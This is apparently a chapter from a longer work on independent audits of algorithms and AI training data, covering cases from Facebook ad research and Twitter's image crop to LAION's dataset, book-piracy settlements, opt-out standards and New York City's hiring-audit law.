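Public records laws, which let ProPublica request records from a sheriff, don't cover Facebook. The company published an archive of political ads, but in 2021 the archive didn't show how advertisers had chosen their audiences. To fill this gap, the Ad Observatory at New York University (NYU) recruited volunteers to install a browser extension that copied the ads Facebook showed them and Facebook's explanation of why they were seeing each one. The Markup's *Facebook vs. Independent Research* (2021) traces the tool to work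 that the publication's founder had begun at ProPublica in 2017. Laura Edelson, one of the NYU researchers, said the team had found flaws in the archive and misinformation in political ads.

On 3 August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers studying political ads on the platform. Writing for the company in *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People’s Privacy*, Clark (2021) said the researchers had collected data by unauthorised means after months of talks about a safer alternative. Rappler's *Facebook disables New York University accounts studying political ads on platform* quotes his complaint that their browser extension collected usernames and links to profiles, some of them not public. The researchers told the Columbia Journalism Review that they had taken precautions to avoid collecting users' names, ID numbers and lists of friends,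 and that thousands of people had willingly installed the extension. Mozilla, maker of the Firefox browser, said it had reviewed the extension's code before recommending it.

Clark also wrote that Facebook had acted in line with its privacy programme under an order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. Two days later Levine (2021), the agency's acting head of consumer protection, told Mark Zuckerberg in *Misleading Claims Regarding FTC Consent Decree* that it was "inaccurate" to suggest the order had required the shutdown. Facebook had already acknowledged this. According to Verdict, the Knight First Amendment Institute, which represented the researchers, asked Facebook to add an exception for public-interest research to its terms of service.

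Fortune (2021) reported that Facebook had cut off the team's access to the political ad archive, but that the team was still receiving data from the extension. Facebook's official alternative, a dataset for researchers, had large gaps. A U.S. Senate (2021) letter, citing press reports, asked why the dataset covered only the three months before the November 2020 election and left out ads that fewer than 100 people had seen. An auditor looking for narrowly targeted messages would especially want those ads. In May 2022 the company, by then called Meta, began giving approved academics targeting information for individual political ads, but it did not attribute this concession to the NYU project.

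AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit group in Berlin, audited Instagram, which Facebook owned. From March 2020, about 1,500 volunteers installed a browser extension that recorded what appeared in their feeds. An early analysis compared the pictures that selected accounts had posted with those that Instagram showed to volunteers. Pictures of women in underwear or bikinis were 54% more likely to appear than their share of the accounts' posts would predict, and pictures of food or landscapes were about 60% less likely. The analysis covered only a few dozen accounts, and Facebook called it flawed.

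In May 2021 Facebook told AlgorithmWatch that the project broke its terms of service and might violate European privacy law, because the people whose posts appeared in the feeds had not agreed to the collection. Facebook also warned of "more formal engagement", which AlgorithmWatch took as a threat to sue. Facebook denied making such a threat. AlgorithmWatch said it could not risk a legal fight with such a large company. It ended the project in July and deleted the data, and no court ever ruled on Facebook's privacy argument.

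### Access under Article 40

AlgorithmWatch made its case public in August 2021, while the European Union (EU) was negotiating the Digital Services Act. The European Commission's draft of December 2020 already gave approved academics a right to request data, so the push for researcher access predated the shutdowns. But the shutdowns gave campaigners evidence that researchers couldn't rely on a platform's goodwill. The final law, adopted in October 2022, extended access to more organisations, including some non-profits. The two shutdowns probably contributed to this change, but many others besides AlgorithmWatch had lobbied for it, and the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen had testified to the European Parliament in November 2021.

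Article 40 of the Act applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers, including those at qualifying non-profits, can ask the platform directly for data that is already public on its site. For internal data, such as records of what the platform recommended to whom, they must go through a regulator:

1. The researcher applies to the regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base, which is often Ireland. The applicant must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose the funding, protect the data and promise to publish the results free of charge.
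2. The regulator checks that the project needs the data to study risks to society in the EU, or the platform's measures against them. If so, it sends the platform a formal request.
3. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It can object only that it doesn't have the data, or that access would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets.
4. The regulator decides on the objection, and the platform must then provide the data.

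Applications for internal data opened on 29 October 2025, more than four years after AlgorithmWatch ended its project. Access to public data began earlier and has also caused disputes. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made such access too burdensome. In December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers.

In the audits that Facebook opposed, volunteers' extensions recorded what the platform displayed. Under Article 40, the platform supplies the data, and an auditor may have no independent way to check it. Privacy measures can also make the results less accurate. Zaccour and colleagues simulated audits of two models, one predicting reoffending and the other health insurance coverage, and found that common ways of reducing and anonymising individual records could greatly increase the error in measured gaps between groups. They also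 point out that European access rules focus on online platforms and leave out most software that public bodies use to make decisions. The Act separately requires yearly audits, and those auditors don't need to use Article 40.

### Twitter's crop

Users could audit Twitter's image cropping without access to the company's records. Since 2018 Twitter had used a model, trained on data about where people look, to choose which part of a large picture to show in a preview. In September 2020 users began posting tall images with a white person's face at one end and a Black person's at the other. In the best-known test, the programmer Tony Arcieri used photos of Barack Obama and the Republican senator Mitch McConnell, and the preview showed McConnell regardless of which face was on top.

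Like Buolamwini's counter-demos, these tests could not show how often the model failed. But anyone could repeat one in a minute, and Twitter could not dismiss the results as fabricated. Nor could it block the method without blocking ordinary posts. Twitter replied that it had found no racial or gender bias when it tested the model before launch, but accepted that it needed to do more.

Twitter published its own study, *Image Cropping on Twitter* by Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, in May 2021. They paired photographs of celebrities from different groups and recorded which one the model cropped to. The results differed from an even chance by 4% in favour of white people over Black people and by 8% in favour of women over men. The difference in favour of white people was 7% among women and 2% among men. They found no sign that the model focused on women's bodies, another complaint from users.

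The racial gap was much smaller than the viral examples suggested, yet Twitter dropped the automatic crop for ordinary photographs in its phone apps that month. It concluded that people should decide how to crop their own pictures, a choice that a lower error rate would not have given them. The public tests very probably caused the change, since Twitter said users' complaints prompted its review, and it had kept the crop for more than two years before those complaints.

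In August 2021 Twitter released the model's code for a "bias bounty", a contest that paid outsiders for finding harms, as software companies pay for reports of security flaws. Bogdan Kulynych, a graduate student in Switzerland, won the $3,500 first prize. He altered artificial faces step by step and found that the model favoured slimmer, younger and lighter-skinned versions. Other entrants found that it tended to crop out people with white hair and favoured English over Arabic text. The programme did not become permanent, and in November 2022, after Elon Musk bought Twitter, the company dismissed nearly all of the team that had run the study and the contest.

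### The Dutch student-grant checks

A scoring system can discriminate without machine learning. Between 2012 and 2023 the Dutch education agency, DUO, used a simple scoring rule to look for students who claimed the higher grant for living away from home while still living with their parents. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the rule gave each student between 0 and 180 points based on type of education, age and distance from the parents' address. Vocational students, younger students and those who lived close to their parents scored higher. Staff used the scores to help decide whom to investigate. The rule scored more than 350,000 students and did not use data on their ethnic background.

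In June 2023 Dutch journalists reported that nearly all the accused students represented by a group of lawyers came from migrant families. Students who hire lawyers are not a random sample, but the finding prompted an official investigation. DUO asked the national statistics office for figures on students' origins and gave its own data to Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit. Algorithm Audit thus had the agency's cooperation, unlike the journalists, who had carried out an outside audit.

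The statistics office supplied only group totals, because privacy law restricts data on ethnicity. Holstege and colleagues later tested whether an auditor could have found the problem without those totals. Their program sorted 214,599 students from 2014 into clusters, using only the rule's three inputs and its high-risk labels. The rule had labelled half the students in one cluster high risk, but only 3% in another. Using the official totals, they estimated that 41% of students in the first cluster and 10% in the second had a non-European background. An auditor could use the same method wherever ethnic data is missing, though a cluster only shows where to look for discrimination and doesn't prove it.

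This audit measured how often the rule flagged each group, not how often it was wrong, because staff had checked only 3,179 of the students. In the COMPAS dispute, that choice would have invited the reply that the groups' base rates differed. The Dutch auditors had a stronger case under European discrimination law, which treats a neutral-looking rule that puts one ethnic group at a disadvantage as indirect discrimination unless it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. DUO's aim of preventing fraud was legitimate, but Holstege and colleagues write that its rule lacked justification.

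DUO stopped using the rule in 2023. In 2024 the education minister apologised on behalf of the government for indirect discrimination, and the government announced €61 million in compensation. The concession covered one agency, but the chair of the Dutch data protection authority warned that discriminatory rules of this kind were "around every corner" in government.

### Uber drivers' own records

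Uber made no comparable concession to its British drivers. The company once took a fixed share of each fare, first 20% and later 25%. In 2023 it introduced dynamic pricing, which sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip. It stopped showing drivers the fare and barred them from asking passengers what they had paid.

The 258 drivers in the audit by Binns and colleagues got around this by having Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit, request their data from Uber. The records still included fares, but the auditors had to match them with payments by time because Uber had left out trip numbers. Drivers also helped choose the questions, including how to count working time. Uber counts only the drive to a passenger and the trip itself, whereas a British employment tribunal had also counted time spent waiting for a request.

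Average pay by the tribunal's definition fell from £22.20 an hour in the year before dynamic pricing to £19.06 in the year after, adjusted for inflation and before costs such as fuel. By Uber's definition, it fell only from £37.01 to £35.91. Of the 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour afterwards.

An Uber spokesman had told the press that the company's share of fares had been stable for years. The audit confirmed this for the mean, which stayed at 25%, but found that the median had risen to 29%. For example, if Uber took −10%, 20%, 29%, 40% and 46% of the fares on five trips, the mean would be 25% and the median 29%. A negative share means that Uber paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. Uber tended to take its largest shares from the most expensive trips, so its revenue after drivers' pay rose by 38% per hour of driving between 2020–2022 and 2023–2024,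 even though the mean share hadn't changed.

The drivers were volunteers from a workforce of about 100,000, and those with grievances were probably more likely to take part. The audit also can't separate the effect of dynamic pricing from changes in demand or the number of drivers. Using data rights was slow, because getting full answers from platforms often takes complaints to regulators and help from lawyers.

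Around the end of 2024, months before the audit came out, Uber began showing drivers its average weekly share, but not its share of each trip. Worker Info Exchange has since used the findings to press British cities for public data on ride-hailing. In the United States, a similar project called FairFare influenced a Colorado law that requires platforms to tell drivers the fare, distance and direction before they accept a ride.

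## Searching the data behind generative AI, 2021–2026

Uber drivers could ask for their records because the company kept them under each driver's name, but Stability AI, the London company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, had no such records of the illustrators whose drawings it used to train the program. Most of Stable Diffusion's training data came from LAION-5B, a public collection, so outsiders could search it. In September 2022, a month after Stable Diffusion came out, the musician Holly Herndon and her husband, Mat Dryhurst, founded Spawning, according to VentureBeat. Its website Have I Been Trained? let people look for their pictures in the collection. Journalists later built similar tools for pirated books and songs.

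### How the search works

An image generator learns from pairs of pictures and captions. LAION, a German non-profit that received funding from Stability AI, collected 5.8 billion such pairs without paying anyone to write a caption. It started from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. A web page's code links to each picture and often includes a short description called alt text, which software can read aloud to blind visitors. LAION extracted the links and descriptions, then used OpenAI's CLIP model to check whether each description fitted its picture.

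CLIP turns a picture or a piece of text into a list of numbers, called a vector. OpenAI trained it so that a picture and a fitting description get vectors that point in nearly the same direction. Cosine similarity measures how close two directions are:

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| × |*v*|)

A similarity of 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction, and a similarity near 0 means that they have little in common. CLIP vectors contain hundreds of numbers, but in a simplified example with two, the word "cactus" might have the vector (0.8, 0.6), one picture (0.6, 0.8) and another (−0.6, 0.8). All three vectors have a length of 1, so the similarity is the sum of the products of the matching numbers, which is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 for the first picture and −0.48 + 0.48 = 0 for the second. For LAION-400M, a smaller dataset from 2021, LAION dropped every image-text pair with a similarity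 below 0.3.

The result is a table with billions of rows. Spawning's *Opt-outs that Work in the World of AI Data Scraping* describes the table's main columns, which hold the link, the caption, the similarity score and the estimated chances that the picture has a watermark or is "unsafe". The pictures stay on the websites where LAION found them, and a developer training a model runs a program to download them from the links. No column records the web page where a link appeared, so the table doesn't show who made a picture or what licence it had.

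Have I Been Trained? searched the table with the same kind of vectors. When someone typed a phrase or uploaded a picture, the site turned it into a vector and displayed the pictures whose vectors were closest. This could find a drawing even if its caption didn't name the artist, but it also returned similar drawings by other people, so users had to pick out their own work by eye.

Some people found medical photographs as well as artwork. The Decoder's *A new website makes AI training images searchable* reports that an artist called Lapine found a photograph of her face that a doctor had taken in 2013 for her medical file. She had agreed to its use only in that file. The doctor died in 2018, and she doesn't know how the picture reached the web. The technology site Ars Technica then found thousands of similar patient photographs in the dataset.

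### What a match proves

A match proves that the dataset contains a link to the picture. Three more things must be true before anyone can conclude that a particular model learned from it:

- The developer used that part of the dataset. Stable Diffusion learned from subsets of LAION-5B with over 2.3 billion pictures, so more than half of the pairs in the full table played no part.
- The picture was still there when the developer followed the link. Spawning points out that an address which once led to a cactus may later lead to a platypus.
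- The picture passed the developer's own filters. For Stable Diffusion 3, *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024) lists filters against sexual content, pictures with low predicted aesthetic scores, and duplicates.

Ars Technica wrote that image generators had "likely" learned from many of the patient photographs, which is about as much as a search can support. A missing match proves even less, because other companies trained on private collections that no public tool covers, and the dataset may contain a copy of the same drawing under another web address.

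A match also does not show that a model can reproduce the picture. In *Getty v Stability AI*, a copyright case in London, the court's glossary defined memorisation as what happens when a model is "over-exposed" to one training image linked to a particular concept (UK Judiciary's *Getty v Stability AI Appendix A* (2025)). VentureBeat mentions a December 2022 study that found Stable Diffusion and other generators copying training images, so an artist who finds a match has reason to test the model for copying.

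### Spawning's opt-outs

In December 2022 Stability AI promised that owners could use Have I Been Trained? to keep their work out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 3. Emad Mostaque, the company's founder, wrote that there was "no legal reason" for the decision and that he wanted to see how models trained on different data would differ. Spawning very probably caused the promise. It had been talking to Stability AI for months, the company agreed to use Spawning's list, and OpenAI, Google and Midjourney offered artists no such choice at the time. Dryhurst hoped the service would make up for missing regulation, according to an *MIT Technology Review* article in the AI Incident Database.

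Users opted out by searching for their work and marking each match. Spawning recorded the link to each marked picture in a list, and its software let a developer check every link against that list just before downloading. Each opt-out covered only one link, so if a fan had posted the same drawing elsewhere, the artist had to find that copy and opt it out too.

Stability AI also pointed to an older safeguard, the robots.txt file, which website owners can use to tell crawlers (programs that collect web pages) which pages to leave alone. It told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the datasets behind Stable Diffusion respected these files (Stability AI, 2023). But the files help only people who control the website and refused crawlers before Common Crawl visited. Artists often post on sites that belong to others, and Spawning explains that programs that download pictures for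 training usually don't go back to read the file.

By the 3 March 2023 deadline, Spawning had registered opt-outs for about 80 million works. Open Future's *Spawning.ai announces to have collected opt-out requests for 80 million artworks* (2023) reports that just over 40,000 came through the search tool. Platforms such as ArtStation and large rights holders such as Shutterstock registered the rest in bulk. The Decoder's *Artists remove 80 million images from Stable Diffusion 3 training data* puts the total at about 3% of the pictures used for training. That summer Stability AI told a US Senate hearing that it had received more than 160 million opt-out requests, according to Digiday.

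Stable Diffusion 3 arrived in early 2024, and Spawning's *In the EU, Opt-outs Are the Way Forward* announced that Stability AI had removed opted-out pictures from the training data for both that model and Stable Cascade. This is the best evidence that the company kept its promise, but it comes from a partner with an interest in the scheme's success. The Stable Diffusion 3 paper doesn't list opt-outs among its filters, though it may not describe every step. Outsiders can't check, because Stability AI did not publish the list of pictures it used. The European Open Source AI Index's *Stable Diffusion* entry, which covers the later version 3.5, calls the company's language about its data "not very clear". Have I Been Trained? could search the earlier training data because it was public, but it had no way to verify the first model that was supposed to respect its opt-outs.

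Opt-outs also drew criticism for leaving the work to artists. *Artists can now opt out of generative AI. It's not enough* estimated that opting out 100 million pictures, at one minute each and $15 an hour, would take $25 million worth of time, about a quarter of all the money Stability AI had raised. The estimate assumes that artists handle every picture individually, whereas the 80 million opt-outs show that platforms can do it in bulk much more cheaply. But that supports the essay's larger argument that individuals could not solve the problem. According to the essay, many artists didn't know that developers had used their work. If Stability AI had needed permission, it would have had to find the artists and leave out of its training data every picture whose owner never answered.

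Spawning itself moved towards permission-based training data. *Announcing Source.Plus* introduced a collection of nearly 40 million pictures that were in the public domain or whose owners had waived their rights, and promised to add works that artists could license for a fee. Spawning added face search to its search tool in September 2025, but by April 2026 the site was "under maintenance", according to the profile *Spawning Do Not Train Registry*. Few websites adopted Spawning's ai.txt, a file in which website owners state their wishes about AI training. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC) surveyed 502 news publishers and found that four had one (IPTC's */ai.txt*).

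### Two audits of LAION's data

LAION put its data online so that others could inspect it, and two groups of outside auditors found serious problems.

| | Birhane and two colleagues, 2021 | David Thiel, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | LAION-400M, about 414 million pairs | LAION-5B, about 5.8 billion pairs |
| Method | Queries on a public search page, then a text search of captions and links | Comparison with known child abuse images, a search for similar pictures, and classifiers |
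| Main findings | Pornography, depictions of rape, racist and sexist stereotypes | 3,226 entries that he suspected of being child abuse images |
| What LAION did | Left the dataset online and released one 14 times as large | Withdrew the dataset on the day it heard |

Abeba Birhane and her colleagues began with the kind of search page that Have I Been Trained? later offered artists. In *Multimodal datasets* they report that searches for harmless words such as "aunty", "Asian" and "nun" returned pictures from pornographic websites. Because the search software might have been at fault, they also checked the table of captions and links itself. Of the 34,516 captions that contained "Desi", a word for people from South Asia, 34% had a sexual or violent term in the caption or link. The share was 28% for "Latina" and 16% for "nun". These shares may be too high, because the terms included "hot",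 and a plain text search for "hot" also finds "photo" and "hotel".

LAION automatically labeled images for explicit content and had estimated that explicit pictures made up less than 1% of its data. Of the 11,782 suspicious "Desi" entries, it had labeled 164 "NSFW" (not safe for work) and 9,327 "unlikely". Even if many of these entries were innocent, the small number labeled NSFW cast doubt on LAION's estimate.

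In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023), a researcher at the Stanford Internet Observatory, searched training data for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Child protection organisations keep lists of hashes, short digital fingerprints calculated from known abuse images. A cryptographic hash matches only an identical file, while a perceptual hash also matches slightly altered copies. Thiel used both kinds, then searched for similar pictures that were not yet on any list. He found many hundreds of known images and many new ones that outside organisations then verified.

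LAION (2024) writes that it learned of the report from the news agency Bloomberg on 19 December 2023, one day before publication, and took the dataset and its known derivatives offline. The audit caused the withdrawal, because LAION names the report as its reason, it acted the same day, and LAION-5B had been online for well over a year.

The responses probably differed mainly because of the law. Adult pornography and racist captions are mostly legal to link to, so LAION could treat Birhane's findings as a matter of filtering and answer that a research dataset should reflect the web as it is. In most countries, however, possessing or distributing child abuse images is a crime whatever the purpose, and any researcher who followed all the links in LAION-5B risked downloading some. Thiel's evidence also consisted of individual entries that child protection organisations could confirm, whereas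 *Multimodal datasets* reported rates that LAION could dispute. And Birhane's team had asked LAION for a stricter licence, not to withdraw the data.

LAION complained that Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months and should have told LAION before telling the press, as people who find security flaws normally do. This is only LAION's account, but if it is accurate, the complaint is sound. The *Gender Shades* auditors had given three companies about seven weeks' warning of a less urgent problem, and LAION's quick response in December suggests that it would have acted on an earlier warning.

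LAION took eight months to repair the dataset. The Internet Watch Foundation in Britain and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection gave it 16.2 million hashes, and Thiel gave it another 3,114. LAION could compare these with its data without opening any illegal pictures, because it had calculated a hash for every picture in early 2023, after other researchers showed that attackers could swap the pictures behind the links. That earlier study therefore made it easier for LAION to act on Thiel's. On 30 August 2024, LAION released the cleaned dataset, Re-LAION-5B, with 2,236 matching links removed.

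LAION calls 2,236 a strict upper bound on the number of links to suspected abuse images, and argues that many of the links were already dead. This bound holds only for pictures that were on the lists and had not changed by a single byte. Thiel had suspected 3,226 entries, of which LAION counts 1,008 as validated, so the true figure could be higher or lower than LAION's. In the same clean-up, LAION also removed about 65 million pairs that an automatic score rated as almost certainly unsafe and whose text contained suspicious keywords, and it offers a stricter version with 176 million pairs removed. Human Rights Watch separately reported 399 links to pictures that might reveal private information about children, and LAION removed the matching links.

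People who already had LAION-5B could compare their copy with the new table and delete whatever was missing from it. The missing entries include millions of harmless links, so the comparison doesn't reveal which ones are illegal. Nobody has counted how many people did this, and models trained on the old data remain in circulation. The cleaned version has found users, whereas only one of 65 models had adopted the cleaned ImageNet. *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (October 2026) describes training an image generator on Re-LAION data. Its developers also tried a filter of their own, unrelated to LAION's safety work, but dropped it after the model's score for drawing legible text fell from 0.52 to 0.12. Developers have a practical reason to keep as much data as they can, which makes voluntary removal harder to rely on.

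In 2024 several AI companies also agreed to principles that included keeping child abuse images out of training data. Thorn's *Safety by Design three-month progress report* (2024) tracks the progress of two of them, based on their own reporting. The agreement came after Thiel's report, but the progress report doesn't show that one led to the other.

### Pirated books

In September 2023 *The Atlantic* published a search engine for Books3, a collection of about 183,000 pirated books that developers had used to train language models. In March 2025 it added one for LibGen, a much larger archive of pirated books and papers. Finding a book is simpler than finding a picture because the tool can look up the title or author instead of comparing vectors. But as with pictures, finding a work in the archive does not establish that a particular model was trained on it. The Decoder's *The Atlantic's new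 tool lets you check if your work was used* cites court documents as evidence that Meta trained its Llama models on LibGen, while OpenAI said that the current versions of ChatGPT did not contain LibGen data, which leaves open whether earlier versions did.

The comedian Sarah Silverman and two novelists sued Meta and OpenAI in July 2023, two months before the Books3 search appeared, so the tools did not start the authors' lawsuits. Their evidence against Meta came from the company's own research paper, which had named Books3 as a source. The case against Meta influenced the LibGen search, which *The Atlantic* built after the case had revealed the company's use of that archive.

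Three writers sued Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in August 2024. The Books3 list had been public for almost a year and may have encouraged them, but the case depended on documents from the lawsuit that no search engine could have supplied. These showed that Anthropic had downloaded millions of books from LibGen and another pirate library. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on books was fair use, a legal form of copying under American law, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. The company then agreed to pay about $1.5 billion. *Pomagasz AI i nawet o tym nie wiesz?* (Mielnik, 2026) mentions this sum while introducing Polish readers to a tool for checking their own work. The court gave final approval in July 2026, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* in The Rio Times.

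The settlement pays roughly $3,000 for each of about 480,000 books. To qualify, a book had to be among the copies Anthropic had downloaded from the two pirate libraries and have a timely American copyright registration. Appearing in *The Atlantic*'s search tool was not enough, and the settlement had its own searchable list. Books3 was not covered. Authors learned from the public tools that they might have a claim, and the tools helped draw attention to the case, but the payments resulted from what the lawsuit uncovered. The settlement penalized Anthropic for how it had obtained the books and did not create a general duty to ask permission before training.

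*The Atlantic* has kept adding to its collection, now called AI Watchdog. In June 2026 it introduced a search for songs in datasets used by companies including Google and Stability AI, according to Mixmag's *Artists can now check whether their music has been used*.

### Europe's right to opt out

Europe's legal right to opt out is older than any of these tools. The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone copy works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material, if they have lawful access to them. Rights holders can forbid this under Article 4 by reserving their rights in an appropriate way, such as a machine-readable notice, but under Article 3 they can't forbid it for research organisations and cultural institutions doing scientific research. Open Future calls Spawning the first large initiative to use this framework, so the law shaped Spawning's tool.

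Robert Kneschke, a German stock photographer, used Have I Been Trained? to find his pictures in LAION-5B, as Vice reported in 2023. He asked LAION to remove them and then sued, in what became the first important court case about these rules. LAION had downloaded one of his photographs from a stock agency's website to check whether it matched its caption, although the agency's terms of use prohibited automated downloads.

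In September 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court ruled for LAION. It held that compiling a free dataset counted as scientific research, even though companies later trained commercial products on it, so the agency's prohibition had no effect. The judges added, without having to decide the point, that a prohibition in ordinary language might count as machine-readable because modern AI can understand it. The city's higher court rejected Kneschke's appeal in December 2025, finding that LAION could also rely on the general rule in Article 4 because software could not have reliably understood the agency's wording in 2021.

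The rulings cover LAION's copying when it built the dataset. They don't decide whether Stability AI could lawfully download the same photograph to train a model. A sentence in the terms of use may not be enough, so photographers have a reason to use signals that software can read.

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that offer general-purpose AI models to adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, including opt-outs under the 2019 directive, and to publish a summary of the content they used for training. In the official template, they name the large public datasets they used and list the most heavily used web domains, in most cases the top 10%. A photographer can learn from the summary that a company used LAION-5B or took pictures from a certain website, but not whether it used a particular photograph.

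Schultz's *9 Ways To See A Dataset* describes the Act's disclosure proposals as a response to lawsuits, headlines and protest letters about LAION and the companies that used its data. The search tools supplied examples for that debate, but they were one influence among several. The Act refers to the 2019 directive but not to Spawning.

### California's disclosure law

The link between an audit and a law is better documented in California. In April 2024 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2013* (2024), an analysis of a bill on training data, cited Thiel's report and its 3,226 suspected entries as an example of developers' carelessness. The same passage relied more on a *New York Times* investigation into how Google, Meta and OpenAI had gathered data. Two months later the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2013* (2024) again quoted the newspaper at length, along with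 researchers who wanted better documentation, but did not use Thiel's findings to argue for the bill. Thiel's audit therefore contributed to the law, but the bill's author, Jacqui Irwin, explained the bill mainly as a way to build consumer confidence.

Some of the bill's supporters had also promoted the search tools. The Concept Art Association supported the bill, and the founders of the Transparency Coalition, a campaign group, testified for it and suggested changes to the text (Transparency Coalition's *California approves Training Data Transparency Act, now on Gov. Newsom’s desk*). The Transparency Coalition's *TCAI Guide to Search Tools* recommends both Have I Been Trained? and *The Atlantic*'s Books3 search. The legislature passed the bill with no votes against it, and the governor approved it on 28 September (California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013*, 2024).

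The bill became vaguer before it became law. In April it required a description of "each dataset" a developer had used, but by June it required only a "high-level summary" of the datasets. The final law lists 12 topics for disclosure, including the sources or owners of the data, whether it contains copyrighted material or personal information, and whether the developer bought or licensed it. It applies to systems released since January 2022, and the first disclosures were due on 1 January 2026. Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) found that OpenAI and xAI, the developer of the Grok models, had named only broad groups of sources, such as public internet data and material from partners, so an illustrator still can't look up whether a particular drawing was used.

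AB 2013 would not have exposed what Thiel found either, because none of its 12 topics requires a developer to check its data for abuse images, and a summary doesn't let anyone else check. Thiel and Birhane could audit LAION's data because LAION had published the whole table, while companies that kept their data secret avoided such scrutiny. Dryhurst suspected as early as 2022 that openness had brought LAION and Stability AI more than their share of criticism. The law narrows this difference a little by making secretive developers disclose something about their data.

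Even that is under challenge. TechNet and other industry groups wanted the bill limited to high-risk systems, and the Chamber of Progress, another trade group, warned that it could reveal business strategies. xAI has made a similar argument in court, claiming that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak and could expose its trade secrets. California replies that the law requires only high-level facts about a product, and that xAI hasn't identified a particular secret it would have to publish. A federal judge refused in March 2026 to suspend the law for xAI, and an appeals court heard the case on 18 November. It had not ruled by 28 November, so the duty still applies.

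### Signals that crawlers can read

Most machine-readable opt-outs owe more to publishers and search engines than to artists. Website owners had used robots.txt to manage search engines long before anyone trained an image generator. When developers began naming the crawlers they used for AI, publishers could block each one. The IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals* finds that 41.3% of the news publishers surveyed block Common Crawl's crawler and 38.5% block ByteDance's. These shares are far higher than the 0.8% that had adopted Spawning's ai.txt, probably because publishers already had a robots.txt file and only needed to add a line to it.

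Ippolito and Yu's *DONOTTRAIN* also proposed a separate file for AI training and a tag inside each image file. The tag would have stayed with copies of a picture, which Spawning's link-based list could not do. The network company Cloudflare devised a line for robots.txt that lets site owners allow search but refuse training. In September 2025, Common Crawl (2025) published the legal opt-out requests it had received, because many users of its archive didn't know about them. It has since marked that announcement as obsolete.

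The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is trying to agree on one vocabulary. Nottingham and Krishnan report that some participants at a workshop on the subject worried that more opt-outs would leave less data for AI. The current draft, *AI Preference Attachment* (Illyes and Thomson, 2026), would let a website state its preferences either in robots.txt or in the information that a server sends with each file. The second method can cover individual pictures, which is what Spawning had wanted, but only the server's operator can use it, so an artist who posts on someone else's platform would still depend on that platform.

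On 30 October 2026 Kevin Kelley of Anthropic submitted a simpler proposal to the IETF, a single entry in robots.txt that opts a site out of AI training by every company that recognises it. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* that Anthropic is introducing support now, OpenAI promised to follow within months, and Google plans to do so in 2027. Microsoft also supports the idea, but Meta has made no commitment. The IETF has not approved the proposal.

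The signal is a request and doesn't block crawlers. Abu-Fadel cites a firm that tracked more than 50 publisher websites and found that only 0.15% of about a billion requests from the four companies' crawlers in 30 days were for robots.txt. This low percentage doesn't show whether the crawlers obeyed the file, because they need to read it only occasionally. It still comes to 1.5 million requests, or up to about 1,000 per website per day. Noncompliance is better documented among programs that fetch pages at a chatbot user's request. Fox (2026), in *Complete Reference On Allowing & Blocking LLM Crawlers*, notes that most of these programs ignore robots.txt.

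Critics of the token repeat the objection that artists faced in 2023. Alex Springer of SPUR, a coalition of publishers, reads the proposal as permitting training unless a website refuses. Under Cloudflare's version, by contrast, a website that states no preference neither grants nor refuses permission. Paul Bannister of the media company Raptive called the token "window dressing", though he thought it worth having as one more control. He pointed out that the four companies have not promised to stop buying material from other firms that scrape the web or using Common Crawl, the archive from which LAION took its links.

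## When the law requires an audit: hiring tools and large platforms, 2021–2026

Companies that run crawlers can choose whether to respect an opt-out, but legislators have made audits compulsory for hiring software and the largest online platforms. New York City's Local Law 144, passed in November 2021, requires employers to publish yearly bias audits of the software they use to choose staff. *Null Compliance* (2024) calls it the first law of its kind in the world. The first yearly audits under the EU's Digital Services Act appeared in late 2024. Under both laws, the auditor works for a client with an interest in the result.

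### What Local Law 144 requires

The law covers software that scores, classifies or recommends candidates for hiring or promotion. An employer may use such software only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates about the software. The city began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023, after two public hearings and several changes to the rules, according to CIO Dive.

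The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the highest group's selection rate

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply for a job and the software advances 50 men and 40 women. The women's impact ratio is 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.8, which just satisfies the four-fifths rule that federal agencies use as a rough test for discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.3 has met the city's requirement and can keep using the software, though it may face trouble under federal law.

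Auditors must calculate impact ratios by sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations such as Black women. They may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, and they don't have to look at age, disability or pregnancy. *Gender Shades* had divided its results similarly, but the impact ratio comes from employment law, and Gerchick and colleagues don't credit any particular outside audit with the city's decision to legislate.

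Some hiring tools give each candidate a score instead of a yes or no. For these tools, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, although an employer may interview only the highest scorers. The table shows an invented case.

| | Men | Women | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 | |
| Applicants scoring above the median | 50 | 50 | 1.0 |
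| Applicants among the 20 highest scores, who get interviews | 18 | 2 | 0.11 |

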